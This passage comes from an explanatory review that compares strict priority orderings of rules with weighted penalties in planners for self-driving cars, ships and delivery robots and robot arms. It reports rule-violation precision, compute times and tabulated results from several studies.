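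The result is still plausible, because a cascade that finds the best plan at every step can do badly over a whole drive. The monitored planner never called the cascade in at least one of the scenarios it won at the vehicle-overlap level. The calibrated weights were not clearly better than the heuristic ones, with five wins, two ties and four losses.

None of these planners was fast enough to drive a real car. A new plan was due every 0.1 seconds, and even the fastest planner took about 11 times that long. The cascade took more than nine times as long as the weighted planner, although it solves only four problems per step instead of one. The monitored planner called the cascade at 35% of steps, well above the 20% ceiling set in advance, and so lost about half of the time that weighting saves.

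### Agreement with the cascade is not safety

The clearest benefit of calibration was that the weighted planner's rule violations coincided more often with the cascade's. The researchers grouped violations into episodes and matched a planner's episode with one from the cascade if the two overlapped for at least half of the time from the earlier start to the later end. Precision is the share of a planner's episodes that had a match.

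At the main legal level, 16 of the 69 episodes under heuristic weights had a match, a precision of 0.232. With calibrated weights, 25 of 54 had a match, a precision of 0.463. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.02 to 0.48, so the true gain could be very small. Precision also rose at the vehicle-overlap level, from 0.188 to 0.438, but there were too few episodes to rule out chance.

This measure treats the cascade's violations as the correct ones. A planner that copied all of them would have a precision of 1, while a planner that broke no legal rules would have no episodes to match. At the vehicle-overlap level, the cascade had 28 episodes and the heuristic and calibrated weights had 16 each, so the weighted planners did better by episode count than the reference they were supposed to imitate.

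All the evidence comes from one vehicle model and one simulator, with one example of each type of scenario. The company that built the planner also wrote the program that scored it. A second, independently written evaluator confirmed all 55 vehicle overlaps it checked, but it was calibrated well enough to confirm results only for the overlap rule.

### A faster planner with widely separated weights

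In July 2026 the same group had described a planner fast enough for practical use, in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026). It has four tiers of rules, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, which keeps the problem small. The penalties are squared hinges, which made the solver more reliable than plain hinges would have, but they allow small breaches in every tier.

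The median plan took 28 milliseconds to compute on a workstation. A few took longer, up to 5.74 seconds, so the researchers stopped the solver after 90 milliseconds and used its best answer so far. This limit cut the longest time to 104 milliseconds and affected 11.9% of plans. The 1.14 seconds in the August study is therefore probably due more to an unoptimised program than to the computation that weighting requires.

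The planner drove 150 scenarios based on recordings from Waymo. On 16 safety and regulatory rules, its average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. To find out whether the order of the tiers mattered, the researchers also gave all the tiers equal weights:

| Weights | Average difference from human drivers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 million, 100,000, 100, 1 | −0.04 |
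| 10,000 for every tier | −0.91 |
| 100 million for every tier | −1.03 |

Separating the tiers helped, but making every penalty larger did not. In a further test on 40 scenarios, the researchers kept the overall size of the weights constant and increased the ratio between neighbouring tiers from 1 to 1,000, which reduced the shortfall from 1.08 to 0.68 points. This is good evidence that ordered weights beat unordered ones. The study did not include a cascade, so we can't tell from it whether a strict order would do better still.

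The average also hides losses on important rules. Compliance fell by 2.9 points on the rule against leaving the traversable road surface, which is at level 9 of the 0-to-10 priority scale, and rose by 2.6 points on following distance, at level 3. Averaging lets the gain offset most of the loss, which the priority order would forbid. Some of the gain on following distance may not reflect better driving, since the planner can react to the simulated traffic and a replayed human driver can't.

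Hajieghrary and colleagues show that a planner's results can depend heavily on which rules are scored. Two of the 25 rules in their evaluation measured how closely the car followed the recorded driver's path, so any other safe path counted as a violation. The planner lost to the human driver in 44 scenarios and won in 32 when all 25 rules were averaged, but it lost in 30 and won in 34 on the 16 safety and regulatory rules alone.

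### Ships and robots

Matched comparisons seem to be scarcer for vehicles other than cars. At sea, the collision regulations apply to pairs of vessels, so a ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and also turn away for another crossing its path. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* tested partial orders in seven such encounters, with up to four vessels. It certified every rule violation in the chosen plans as either unavoidable or forced by a conflict with a legal requirement that did not rank lower. This tests whether the order can account for each violation, not whether the ships would have done worse with weights.

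In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) ran a closer comparison using a simulated delivery robot. A neural network, which they left unchanged, proposed 16 paths at a time. The robot could not climb steps of 10 cm or more, so avoiding these was the first priority, and keeping off lawns was the second. Their method adjusts each path to reduce driving on grass, but cancels any part of the adjustment that would make the path harder to drive. It then filters the paths by each priority in turn.

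For the weighted version, they tried 12 combinations of weight and step size on the same seven trips they had used to tune their own method, and kept the best three. Each version then made three sets of 60 deliveries. The table gives averages per set, with the range across the three weighted settings.

| Version | Deliveries completed | Grass per trip (m) | Trips with no grass | Failures at steps | Distance per trip (m) |
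|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The priority order did better on both rules and completed more deliveries, but the robot drove about 9 metres further per trip. Jia and How attribute the advantage to the variety of routes. A long delivery can cross far more grass than a short one, so a fixed weight fails on some trips, as it did with the row of parked lorries. In three of the 180 trips that used the priority order, the robot moved onto ground that looked good locally and then couldn't get back onto the pavement, a problem that weights would not fix.

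The priority order lost its advantage when the tasks were more alike. In simulated tasks where a robot arm carried kitchen objects, it succeeded 81% of the time and a tuned weighted sum 78%, and both broke the rules to about the same extent. In another task, the arm had to move a rod through a chosen set of gaps between six obstacles. Both methods reached 100% success at their best settings, but the priority order did so at every setting from 0.1 to 1,000 and the weighted sum only at a weight of 1.

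The best weight also changed when Jia and How made each adjustment to the path larger. With the largest adjustments, success at a weight of 1 fell to 55.6%, while a weight of 0.1 gave 73.3%. The priority method reached 75% without retuning. In a simpler test with three ranked goals, avoiding walls, avoiding lawns and keeping the path short, only five of 20 weightings avoided every wall. The best of those crossed about as much lawn as the priority method, but raising its lawn weight from 3 to 10 sent the path into a wall in 189 of 200 runs.
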